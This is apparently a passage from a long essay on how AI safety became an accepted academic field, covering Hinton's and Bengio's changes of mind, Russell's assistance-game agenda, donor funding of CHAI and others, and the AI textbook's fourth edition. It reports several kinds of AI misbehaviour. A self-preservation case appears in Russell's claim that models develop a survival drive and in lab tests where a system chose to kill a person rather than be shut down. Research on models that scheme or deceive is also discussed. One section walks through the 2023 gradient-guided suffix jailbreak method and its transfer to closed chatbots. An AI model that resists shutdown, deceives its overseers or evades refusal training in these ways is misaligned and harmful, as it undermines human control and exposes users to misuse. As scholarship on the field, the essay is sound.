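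That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the United Kingdom and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute, creating a new kind of employer for people who could test models. The institutes came too late to explain Hinton's or Bengio's change of mind. They also did not bring much public research money in the United States, where Transformer reported in 2025 that federal funding agencies had little interest in alignment research. Students were more interested. Naomi Saphra, the Harvard interpretability researcher, now called safety a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years. This is good evidence that young researchers wanted to work on safety after ChatGPT, but not that hiring committees would reward them for it.

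Earlier technical progress had not always made researchers more worried about AI. Selman thought advances in machine perception had made his colleagues more concerned by 2014, but Toronto Life gives nearly the opposite account of the 2010s, in which people who built real products saw how hard general intelligence would be and stopped worrying about it. Both may be right about different researchers. ChatGPT was harder to dismiss as a narrow tool than a program that labels photographs, because it could write code, summarise a novel and explain a joke.

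### What a university laboratory can test

Most companies let outsiders do little more than send text to a chatbot and read its reply. Some release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. A doctoral student can download such a model, retrain it and study its internal workings without asking permission.

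In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published a method for making chatbots answer requests that their makers had trained them to refuse. They added a string of characters to the end of a forbidden request, then used the weights of an open model to calculate which changes to the string would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. They tried the promising changes, kept the best and repeated the process until the model complied. The resulting strings, many of them gibberish, also worked to varying degrees on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. The researchers found this fault without using any theory of human preferences.

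Open weights let students study how models can be misused, but they also let other people misuse them. Bengio saw this risk early. He worried that a little further training, with very little data and at almost no expense, could turn an apparently innocuous model into a malicious one.

Access to models only partly explains why academics accepted the subject. Less than a decade before 2025, a university could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors. By 2025 a leading model required more than 100,000 of them, according to Transformer, and developers kept the best models closed. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, said many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced systems. University researchers therefore had the best access, relative to companies, when the models were too weak to alarm anyone. Open-weight models let them take part later,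 but often with systems less advanced than the ones that caused the alarm. Some professors deal with this by working at both a university and a company. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at Toronto who studies how training data shapes a model's answers, is also a member of the alignment team at Anthropic, an AI company.

### Why Russell's theory looked beside the point

Russell's argument starts with an objective that people have written down. But the faults that drew researchers to the subject after 2022 came from networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and nobody had specified most of their behaviour.

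In the simplest assistance game, the machine serves the person in front of it. A jailbreak is a prompt from that same person that gets a chatbot to do something its makers trained it to refuse, so a machine that served its user more faithfully would be easier to jailbreak. Russell's broader goal of serving everyone's preferences would rule this out, but the published one-person, one-robot games don't include a method for building such a machine.

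The proofs also begin with the machine's beliefs about human preferences, which the mathematician specifies. Nobody specifies these beliefs in a trained network, and researchers struggle even to find them. Hinton illustrated the difficulty in an interview transcribed by Digital Watch, *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Suppose a network has to answer a yes-or-no question, and its data contain 600,000 weak patterns that favour "yes" and 300,000 equally weak ones that favour "no". The answer is clearly yes, but a full explanation would have to list the patterns, so a person who asks why the network said yes is unlikely to get a simple reason.

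Research on deception fits the language-model explanation less well. Many researchers now test whether models "scheme", or mislead people about what they are doing. But Transformer quotes a team of researchers who warned that most papers claiming to find such behaviour came from a small set of overlapping authors, in a close-knit community that already expected superhuman AI soon. The team feared that these authors would be prone to over-interpret the behaviour. If the team is right, part of the new research came from people who had been worried long before ChatGPT and who could now test their worries on language models.

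Russell now explains the danger of current systems differently. In *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, Sinha's 2026 interview with him for the *Indian Express*, he said that companies train AI to imitate people, that much of what people do comes from wanting to survive, and that the systems "are developing a strong desire to survive" as a result. Such a system would resist shutdown, like his coffee-fetching robot, but nobody would have to give it a badly chosen goal first. He also said that "we do not understand how these systems work" and that the only thing anyone could prove about them is that they are unsafe, whereas his agenda calls for machines that are provably beneficial.

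Russell supported his claim with laboratory tests in which a system chose to kill a person rather than switch itself off. The experimenters set up these choices, and it's unclear how much they reveal about a system's motives. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it was afraid of being shut down. Grosse suggested in University of Toronto Magazine that it might have been echoing something in its training data, such as science fiction about conscious machines. He said he would be much more concerned if some part of the training had rewarded self-preservation.

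Russell's defenders can build on that distinction. After a model has learned to imitate text, companies usually train it further with reinforcement learning, and a reward that leaves something out is the fault Russell described. People also give chatbots goals to pursue. In 2023 Bengio was struck by AutoGPT, a program that cheaply turned a conversational model into an agent acting on the internet. Such an agent, working on a task its user described in a sentence, looks a good deal like the standard model. Russell's theory may therefore describe some of what goes wrong with language models, even if it had little to do with why most computer scientists started looking at them.

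### What Hinton and Bengio said had moved them

Bengio's account is the best test of the rival explanations, because he encountered Russell's book and the language models at different times. He read and evaluated *Human Compatible* before it was published in 2019. He wrote that it "increased my awareness" of the danger and that he understood the argument intellectually. But he still believed that AI research was on a good course and the danger was distant, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

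When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought little had changed beyond more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He told Time that his reaction to ChatGPT had been "visceral", and it took him the winter and much of the spring to adjust.

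Reading Russell's book had not changed Bengio's research, but language models changed his mind within months. But he had already read the book when ChatGPT came out, so his case can't show whether the models alone would have persuaded him. Once alarmed, he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He could reach that conclusion quickly because other people had spent years on the problem. He ended his account by urging the field to discuss the question "what if we succeed?", which Russell had been asking for years.

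Hinton's reasoning was more technical. In an interview in Digital Watch, he said he had been trying to work out how brain-like, analog hardware could run a large language model on 30 watts instead of megawatts. For 50 years he had assumed making computers more like the brain would improve them. In early 2023 he decided digital computers had an advantage no brain could match. Many identical copies of a model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in sentences. He also said he was 75 and would have retired from Google anyway, so his departure is weaker evidence of alarm than the headlines suggested.

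Hinton mentioned neither Russell nor *Human Compatible* in that explanation. Superior intelligence is dangerous only if the machine has some reason to act against people, and Hinton used an older argument to supply that reason, telling Toronto Life that "a natural subgoal for any goal is to get more control". Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell had all made versions of this argument by 2014. Hinton could have learned it from any of them or worked it out himself, so his interviews don't directly support giving Russell the credit.

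Hinton named Grosse as one of the people who urged him to speak publicly. Grosse told University of Toronto Magazine that he had long followed discussions of AI risk and largely accepted the arguments, but had thought the danger was far away. Fast progress in language models led him to refocus his research on safety. He is stronger evidence of academic acceptance than Hinton, because he was a working professor who changed what he studied. The arguments had little effect on either Grosse's or Bengio's research until the models arrived.

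Grosse's Toronto colleague David Duvenaud specialised in safety in about 2021, before ChatGPT. He told Toronto Life that he had feared for his students' job prospects and worried about seeming like "some sort of end-of-the-world street-corner guy". He felt attitudes change in early 2023, which strongly supports the view that language models made the subject less risky professionally. Russell's ideas were still used at Toronto, though. Sheila McIlraith, another computer scientist there, used his coffee robot example to explain how a machine acquires unintended goals, and the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us* described her work as "human-compatible AI". That description is much weaker evidence of influence than a paper that builds on the assistance game.

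LeCun had the same evidence as Hinton and Bengio, but he didn't sign the extinction statement. He thinks machines won't develop destructive drives unless people build them in. Hinton says they differ mainly over how intelligent the systems already are, and that LeCun considers a cat more intelligent. If Hinton is right, researchers' concern about safety depends heavily on their opinion of the machines, as the language-model explanation would predict. But the models didn't force LeCun, an experienced researcher, to accept that the danger is real.

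Researchers already working on AI safety helped organise the public warnings. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, credited Krueger with first proposing the extinction statement, according to KTVZ. Krueger had trained under Bengio in Montreal, interned with Google DeepMind's safety team in 2018 and co-written the 2020 research agenda ARCHES. When Bengio described changing his mind, he thanked Krueger.

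## The view that an outside community and its donors built the field

When Bengio and Hinton became alarmed in 2023, AI safety already had researchers, training courses and rich donors. People who credit the outside community argue that readers of Yudkowsky and Bostrom had built all of this over two decades, mostly without help from computer science departments. On this view, Russell was a valuable recruit to the community, and his centre was one of several projects its donors funded.

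The history of the ideas favours them. Transformer traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky and reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the line of descent runs from Bostrom and Yudkowsky straight to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned their worries into five problems for machine-learning researchers:

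- preventing harmful side effects
- stopping machines from exploiting loopholes in their reward
- supervising machines whose work is expensive to check
- letting machines explore without doing damage
- keeping them reliable in conditions unlike their training

Russell doesn't appear in that line, although he, Dewey and Tegmark had published their own list of technical problems a year earlier.

The community also had money, most of it from effective altruists, who try to work out how donations and careers can do the most good. According to Transformer, their movement began small, concerned largely with malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, and now steers tens of billions of dollars in grants. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who give great moral weight to the people who may live in the distant future. They see even a modest chance that AI could end humanity as a strong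 reason to fund research.

### The grants that reached universities

The first large round of grants came in 2015. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had funded a $10 million programme at the Future of Life Institute, and the institute invited proposals for about $6 million in first-wave grants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. On 1 July, the institute announced 37 research teams that would share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

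The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) named Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and the roboticist Manuela Veloso among the recipients. Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge received £1 million between them, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). That was roughly a fifth of the total, so most of the money went to teams outside the two institutes that had been concerned about AI the longest.

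These grants, made with Musk's money, reached dozens of teams a year before CHAI opened, which counts against the view that donors could find no respectable academics except Russell. But the institute chose the teams six months after it published the open letter, which Russell and Dietterich had both signed. Russell had helped to make it possible for a senior computer scientist to take the money without embarrassment.

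In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CHAI a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre would spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, so the grant covered only part of what he wanted. At the time he also had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust (a British charity), $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from the American military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. He had already committed most of this other money or soon would.

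Open Philanthropy, which Good Ventures co-founded, continued to fund the centre. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a small supplement for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the main renewal to January 2021. More money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that hired staff and bought equipment for the centre.

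| Date | Amount | What it paid for | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of CHAI | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | $705,000 over two years | BERI's work with CHAI, including machine-learning researchers | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2019 | $200,000 over two years | Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers | Good Ventures |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years | Expanded research and student training | Open Philanthropy |
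| 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster and a part-time administrator, through BERI | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 over two years | Stipends, software and computing for interns, through BERI | Open Philanthropy |

These grants total about $20 million, and BERI had also received support in July 2017 and January 2019. The grants for students matter most to academic acceptance, because a donor's stipend lets a doctoral student work on AI safety without a supervisor having to win public money for it.

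### How the community recruits

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, and four colleagues began to study the people such money supported. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that as a graduate student at Berkeley she had kept meeting a tightly clustered group at AI events. Its members weren't mainstream, but they held positions where they could have influence, and she wanted to know what would happen when much more money arrived. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, was then giving money away through the FTX Future Fund. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said her team had started by looking at whom that fund supported.

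The result was *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists in the April 2024 issue of the journal *First Monday*. It is an ethnography, which means that the researchers observed the community's own forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The study's abstract, on the website of Princeton CITP, the university's technology-policy centre, lists four activities that hold the community together:

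- advising people on careers and talking to them on web forums
- forecasting the future of AI
- doing AI safety research
- running prize competitions

These activities reinforce each other. A student who finds a forum through a campus group can read forecasts that make the problem look urgent, get advice on which job to take, and then post research on the same forum. Ahmed told Overthink that people posted without peer review and quickly built on each other's work because they believed there was little time. Most of the people her team noticed had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. The books she named as the community's canon were by Bostrom and the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. She did not mention *Human Compatible*, but a list given in an interview is probably incomplete.

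Ahmed also told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants for course buyouts, which release them from teaching so they can do research. She said they thought of the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere" and didn't look into the donor's wider project. If she is right, donors could increase the amount of safety research without persuading anyone that AI might cause human extinction, and counting grant recipients would overstate how many professors shared the donors' fears.

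The Future Fund's collapse is a partial test of how much any one donor mattered. The fund had announced about $160 million at its launch and had paid $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Some recipients had to return their grants. Ahmed recalled asking her colleagues why their study would still matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023, but by 2024 the community was larger than ever. However, ChatGPT came out the month FTX failed, and other donors kept giving, so the field's survival shows only that it didn't depend on Bankman-Fried.

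Ahmed is a critic of the community, and she called the release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt. The editors of the special issue that carried her paper told Hendrix that they had gathered work on power in AI that was hard to publish elsewhere, and that contributors had reviewed one another's papers. These circumstances don't make the paper's observations wrong, and most of the observations concern public activity that anyone can check. But Ahmed and her colleagues studied the community itself and didn't compare departments that its money had reached with departments it hadn't, so they can't say how much safety research computer science would have accepted anyway.

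### Twenty years of grants and foundings

A genealogy of AI safety that appeared in July 2026 covers the field's funding over a longer period. Its compiler recorded 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, notable publications and the founding of institutes, and assigned them to 129 people and organisations and 18 lines of research. Each entry has a source and a rating of the compiler's confidence in it. The compiler also estimated how much attention each line received by searching for preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

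By this count, Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016, $43.2 million in 2017 and a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. If Open Philanthropy counted all of Russell's grant to launch CHAI in 2016, it made up about 85% of that year's spending. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, more than five times the size of Russell's grant. CHAI received about $20 million of the roughly $304.5 million recorded through 2024, or about 7%. Russell's centre was therefore Open Philanthropy's main investment in technical safety when the programme was small, and a minor one after it grew.

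Governments became large funders in 2023. The genealogy's main entries since then are:

- about $159 million for the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed the AI Security Institute, and the taskforce that preceded it
- $74 million for a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees at ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research
- $36.5 million for Canada's institute and $19.7 million for Australia's
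- $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF)
- about $10 million each for the American institute and the European Union's AI Office

Together these come to roughly $330 million, about as much as Open Philanthropy's recorded total over a decade. But many of the government figures are announced budgets covering several years, and the compiler warns against treating them as money already spent.

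The NSF programme is the closest link between donors and ordinary academic funding. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million, and NSF is where American computer scientists normally apply for grants. Ahmed told Overthink that the community had "spun up" this money to push its ideas through slower, more traditional institutions. A defender could reply that the arrangement exposed those ideas to the judgement of people outside the community. Both may be true, since a donor can persuade an agency to open a competition and still have no say over which proposals other computer scientists think are sound.

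The event counts need more caution than the grants do. The compiler explains that they measure how much was recorded, not how much happened, and that recent years have more entries partly because there were more sources to search. In the genealogy, philosophy and strategy fall from 67% of events in 2005–2013 (six of nine) to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. The explanations of why one event led to another are the compiler's own interpretation. The genealogy also contains at least one error. It gives the 2016 Berkeley grant a term of two years, whereas the donor and Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) both give five.

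Even with those cautions, one comparison weakens the donors' case. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, received only about $1 million in the grants that the compiler could assign to it, yet it had about 37 times as many preprints per grant dollar as the field's average. Evidently, a line of research could grow without donors funding it separately. But the grants leave out company salaries, and AI companies did much of the best-known work on interpretability, so the subject may still have depended on other outside money.

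The genealogy places CHAI under value learning, the study of how machines could learn what people want. It lists few events in value learning after 2021, though researchers still publish on it. The compiler attributes this to other work absorbing it. That could mean that Russell's ideas became ordinary or that researchers moved on to other methods, and a list of events can't show which.

### A field beside the universities

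According to Transformer, much of AI safety research moved to AI companies and to non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests what the most capable models can do. Companies offered access to the best models and far higher pay. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Non-profits offered freedom from commercial pressure and could move faster than a university. If donors had mainly wanted academic acceptance, they would presumably have given most of their money to universities instead.

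Members of the community also built their own ways of training people and publishing. The MATS mentoring programme now admits nearly as small a share of its applicants as Harvard does. A close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds MATS and ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022, instead brought resources to academics. It set up a computing cluster for safety researchers, an online course in machine-learning safety and a fellowship for philosophy professors. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on powerful AI, including universities.

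Many researchers first post their findings on a web forum popular with Yudkowsky's readers or on its more selective offshoot for alignment. To join the offshoot, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and the moderators don't consider professional work on alignment enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the leading edge of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding academic conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, and that nobody had the time or desire to write them.

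Transformer's reporters conclude that this insularity could become a liability. The same people fund, review, employ and befriend one another in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so a few ideas can dominate without enough outside criticism. Hendrycks, a leading figure in the community, has blamed the enthusiasm for tracing a model's inner workings on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. This makes the criticism more credible, because a publication has little reason to exaggerate its donor's faults.

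Academics have replied in several ways to the community's case for working alone. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers don't engage with the main conferences and so "reinvent" methods that already exist. Krueger wrote that unsupported claims on the forum lead established researchers to conclude that its members are confident and ignorant. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave this explanation of why professors join in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

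Defenders of the community can also reply that computer science has drifted towards its habits. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time a conference presents them. Overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reading, and ICML had to condemn the practice. Peer review at its best is better than forum comments, but the peer review that the community left fell short of that.

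Some people now want to keep the separate institutions but open them to inspection. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* described a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes rules to replace some of that trust. Researchers would have to publish their materials, document their claims and disclose attempts to break their own systems, so that strangers could check and challenge the results. Where a paper first appeared would then matter less. So far this is only a proposal, and it gives hiring committees no new reason to value forum posts.

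### Whether Russell was an effect of the money

Russell can be seen as a product of the outside community. He credited his arguments to Bostrom and Omohundro, and he was an adviser to the Cambridge risk centre by May 2014. The community's donors then paid for the meeting that produced the open letter and for CHAI's launch. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to support CHAI substantially in the near future.

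The dates don't support the stronger claim that money created Russell's views. He warned the public in 2014, before Musk's grants and two years before Open Philanthropy's, and he had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since the 1990s. The Leverhulme Trust and the American military's research agency had also funded him, and neither belongs to the community that Ahmed described. The donors funded a professor who already agreed with them, and their money let him employ other people.

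Donors could certainly have funded other professors, as the 37 teams of 2015 show. By the 2020s Open Philanthropy was supporting other laboratories at Berkeley, including $2,587,634 over three years for computing in Jacob Steinhardt's group and $775,000 for Anca Dragan's. But a grant in 2016 to a professor less committed than Russell would probably have paid for only a project and a few students. A centre that recruited several established faculty members and trained doctoral students for a decade needed someone willing to stake their reputation on it.

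Russell and the donors therefore built CHAI together, and each would have struggled to do so without the other. The same isn't true of the field as a whole. Most of Open Philanthropy's later money went elsewhere, and companies and governments now fund a great deal of safety research that Berkeley's example did little to shape.

Public money might also have replaced the donors at Berkeley. Russell had applied for an NSF Expedition grant worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, more than Open Philanthropy's first grant. Open Philanthropy's staff didn't wait for the result, which they expected at least a few months after January 2017, and they thought the competition was very stiff. If NSF had been the only possible funder, CHAI would have opened later, if at all.

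## Did the textbook change what students are taught?

Russell argued in 2014 that value alignment must be an "intrinsic part" of the field's mainstream agenda. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which appeared in April 2020, let him introduce value alignment to students who had never heard of Bostrom or CHAI. He had needed donors to open CHAI, but he needed only his co-author and publisher to change the field's standard textbook.

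A subject usually enters textbooks only after academics have accepted it. Its inclusion is weaker evidence of acceptance here, because Russell, the subject's best-known advocate, co-wrote the book. The new pages are good evidence of what Russell and Norvig believed by 2020, but they changed computer science only if lecturers assigned them and students learned something they wouldn't have learned otherwise.

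### Risk in the third edition

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2009, five years before Russell's public warnings. In the preface they defined AI as the study of agents that perceive their environment and act in it. They also listed the main changes since the previous edition, which included new material on planning, probability, machine learning and web search but nothing on risk or ethics.

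The book did cover both, briefly. Section 26.3, "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence", ran for six pages near the end. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the section in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* on its website. The section's first five risks were lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, the loss of people's sense of being unique, harmful uses of AI, and a loss of accountability. Russell and Norvig gave each a paragraph or two.

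They then turned to the danger that interested Yudkowsky and to his idea of "Friendly AI", machines designed to be benevolent and to stay that way. They called this a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that self-interested parties produce a good result. Designers would have to put evolving AI systems under "checks and balances" and give them "utility functions that will remain friendly". A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In the forum thread *provided that the machine is docile enough*, one reader doubted that Yudkowsky had ever thought the difficulty lay in checks and balances.

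Whatever Yudkowsky meant, this was still the standard model. Designers were supposed to choose a good objective and make sure it stayed good. Russell and Norvig had not yet suggested that the machine should be uncertain about its objective.

Students who never reached page 1034 could still have come across the subject. According to a 2011 forum post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, the first chapter mentioned the singularity on page 12 and Friendly AI on page 27. The last section before the appendices, 27.4, was two pages long and titled "What If AI Does Succeed?" Russell and Norvig also thanked Yudkowsky and Omohundro, among well over a hundred other people, for helpful comments. So the outside community's ideas were in the standard textbook before Russell had his own agenda.

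### What moved to the front in 2020

Russell and Norvig raise the problem within the first five pages of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, in section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines". They write that the standard model "is probably not the right model in the long run" because it assumes that people will give the machine a complete objective.

The standard model suits chess and route-finding because they come with an objective built in. Choosing an objective for driving is harder. A car whose only goal was safety would never leave the garage, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept to reach the destination. Someone also has to decide how much the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it should brake. Russell and Norvig think these questions are difficult to answer in advance.

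Russell and Norvig also explain why researchers had been able to ignore the problem. For most of the field's history, AI systems stayed in laboratories and simulators, where a researcher who got the objective wrong could reset the system and try again. That isn't possible once a system is at work in the world. Even a chess machine could be unsafe if it can reason beyond the board. It might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle papers while the opponent is thinking, or seize extra computing power. Russell and Norvig regard such behaviour as the logical result of making victory the only objective.

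Section 1.5, "Risks and Benefits of AI", covers the risk of people losing control of AI. Russell and Norvig compare this to the "gorilla problem", in which gorillas share an ancestor with people but now have almost no say over their own future. They argue that losing control of AI would be a design failure, because people design the systems, and they don't conclude that people should stop building AI. They trace the failure to the "King Midas problem", in which people get exactly what they asked for and then regret it. The remedy they propose is an outline of the beneficial AI agenda.

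The publisher's list of new features for Russell and Norvig (2020), *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a generalised definition of AI systems, in which an agent may be uncertain about the true objectives of the people it works for. The definition is more general in the mathematical sense, because a machine that knows its objective is the special case in which one possible objective has all the probability. The older chapters therefore remain true, and Russell and Norvig could change the definition without rewriting them.

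A reader who posted excerpts from the new edition on a forum in 2020 also noticed that Russell and Norvig made the argument themselves in the introduction, whereas in the 2009 edition they had mostly reported what Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro thought.

### The sections that add material

The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* also contains new sections for lecturers who want to teach the agenda's technical side. Finding them takes some care, because Pearson publishes a US edition with 28 chapters and a Global Edition with 29, and many of the chapter numbers differ. Chapter 27 covers philosophy, ethics and safety in the US edition but computer vision in the Global Edition, so anyone who searches course syllabuses for "Chapter 27" has to know which edition the lecturer used.

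| Subject | Third edition | Fourth edition (US) | Fourth edition (Global) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and benefits of AI | No section in the introduction | 1.5 (3 pages) | 1.5 (3 pages) |
| Preferences the machine doesn't know | No section | 16.7 (4 pages) | 15.7 (4 pages) |
| Game theory | 17.5 and 17.6 | Chapter 18, with assistance games | Chapter 17, with assistance games |
| Inferring rewards from behaviour | No section | 22.6 (3 pages) | 23.6 (3 pages) |
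| Robots working with people | No section | 26.8 (7 pages) | 26.8 (7 pages) |
| Ethics | 26.3 (6 pages) | 27.3 (19 pages) | 28.3 (19 pages) |
| What follows if AI succeeds | 27.4 (2 pages) | No separate section | No separate section |

Chapter 16 of the US edition is about making single decisions. In the third edition, section 16.7 covered expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement. In the fourth, section 16.7 is "Unknown Preferences", and the chapter includes the off-switch result that Russell's group had published in 2017. In the introduction, Russell and Norvig summarise the result by saying that a machine has an incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". A student who reads only this summary would not learn that the person must also be a good enough judge, the condition that caused most of the later argument.

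Russell and Norvig present assistance games in Chapter 18, which covers decisions that involve several agents. The topic has no section heading, so a lecturer skimming the table of contents would see only ordinary game theory. Chapter 22 explains inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell has worked on since the 1990s. The robotics chapter now covers robots that interact with people, and the contributing writers include Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the first papers on assistance games.

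In Chapter 27, Russell and Norvig discuss two difficulties with the agenda: people's choices are an unreliable guide to their preferences, and those preferences may not be consistent. The chapter also covers many other problems. According to the publisher, the new sections include privacy, fairness and the future of work as well as safe AI, and most of that belongs to AI ethics. Fairness research already had its own conference by then, so much of the growth from 6 pages to 19 would probably have happened without Russell's agenda.

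### How much of the book still assumes a given objective

Russell and Norvig acknowledge the limits of the revision. They call it "perhaps unfortunate" that researchers had worked almost entirely within the standard model, so that "almost all of the technical material in this edition reflects that intellectual framework". They describe the new work as "some early results".

The table of contents supports them. The main text of the US edition is 1,022 pages long, and a generous count gives the agenda 61 pages, or about 6%. That count includes every page of the sections on risk, unknown preferences, inverse reinforcement learning, robots and people, and ethics. It also includes all of section 1.1 and all 21 pages on non-cooperative game theory, though most of those 21 pages are not about assistance games. Counting only sections 1.1, 1.5, 16.7 and 22.6 gives 14 pages. Headings are a rough guide,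 since a chapter can contain a paragraph on human preferences that no heading mentions, but a few such paragraphs would still leave the agenda a small share of the book.

The textbook's coverage of deep learning grew from a ten-page section on artificial neural networks in the third edition to two chapters totaling 64 pages in the fourth. Judging by page count, technical progress changed the book far more than Russell's argument did.

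Students still learn to find the best route to a goal, win a game, satisfy a list of constraints, collect the most reward and make the fewest errors on a set of examples. In each case, someone else has already specified the objective. Most of the textbook still describes the successes of this approach, the standard model, although Russell calls it "unworkable as a foundation for further progress" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay that cites the 2020 edition.

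Tanya Braun's slides for a 2020 course at the University of Lübeck, which she adapted in part from Russell's, suggest what a more thorough rewrite might involve. In one example, a classifier labels photographs. Classifiers usually learn to make as few mistakes as possible, with every mistake counting the same. Suppose the classifier gives a 99% chance that a photograph shows a gorilla and a 1% chance that it shows a person. If any mistake has a loss of 1, answering "gorilla" has an expected loss of 0.01, so the classifier gives that answer.

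The alternative is a classifier that is uncertain how much people mind each mistake. If it assigns equal probability to losses of 1 and 1,000 for calling a person a gorilla, the expected loss from answering is 0.01 × 500.5, or about 5, and it will usually do better to say that it doesn't know. A designer could get the same result within the standard model by writing the average loss into a fixed table. But an uncertain machine can also ask people about the doubtful cases and learn which mistakes they mind most.

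The slides also answer the objection that a robot this unsure of what people want would never do anything useful. A robot asked for coffee learns that the person values coffee more than it had assumed, other things being equal. It doesn't need to know the value of anything else in the room as long as it leaves those things as they are. This argument would fit naturally into a chapter on planning, but the textbook's chapters on search and planning still deal with goals that the machine already knows.

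### Russell on the 1994 edition and a fifth

In November 2026 Estonia's public broadcaster asked Russell whether he regretted not building safety and ethics into the foundations of the textbook by 2010. According to ERR Novaator, he suggested it would have been even better to do so in 1994, which he gave as the date of the first edition.

Russell still thinks the framework of that edition was useful. He and Norvig presented AI as the design of intelligent agents and showed how earlier research fitted in. Some researchers had built one part of an agent, while others had built a whole agent for a restricted environment, such as one where the agent can see everything relevant. But he missed that all of this research assumed the standard model. Each kind of research had its own measure of success, such as finding the shortest route, winning a game or frying an egg, so the framework fitted the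 work of the time even though it would fail in the real world.

He attributed the absence of ethics from textbooks partly to the belief that nothing on a screen could hurt anyone, which he said became untenable once courts began using programs to help decide whom to imprison. He now thinks that checking a program's inputs and outputs isn't enough, and that researchers should also ask how people use it and whether they notice its mistakes. His account is a little unfair to his own book, which had six pages on ethics and risk by 2009, though these were easy to skip and the rest of the book didn't depend on them.

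Russell also said that he and Norvig put the fourth edition together in 2019. It describes how to build and train transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and includes text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They finished the revision three years before ChatGPT, so they can't have rewritten the opening chapter in response to the alarm that followed its release. The new opening chapter is one of the few changes that Russell's agenda clearly caused.

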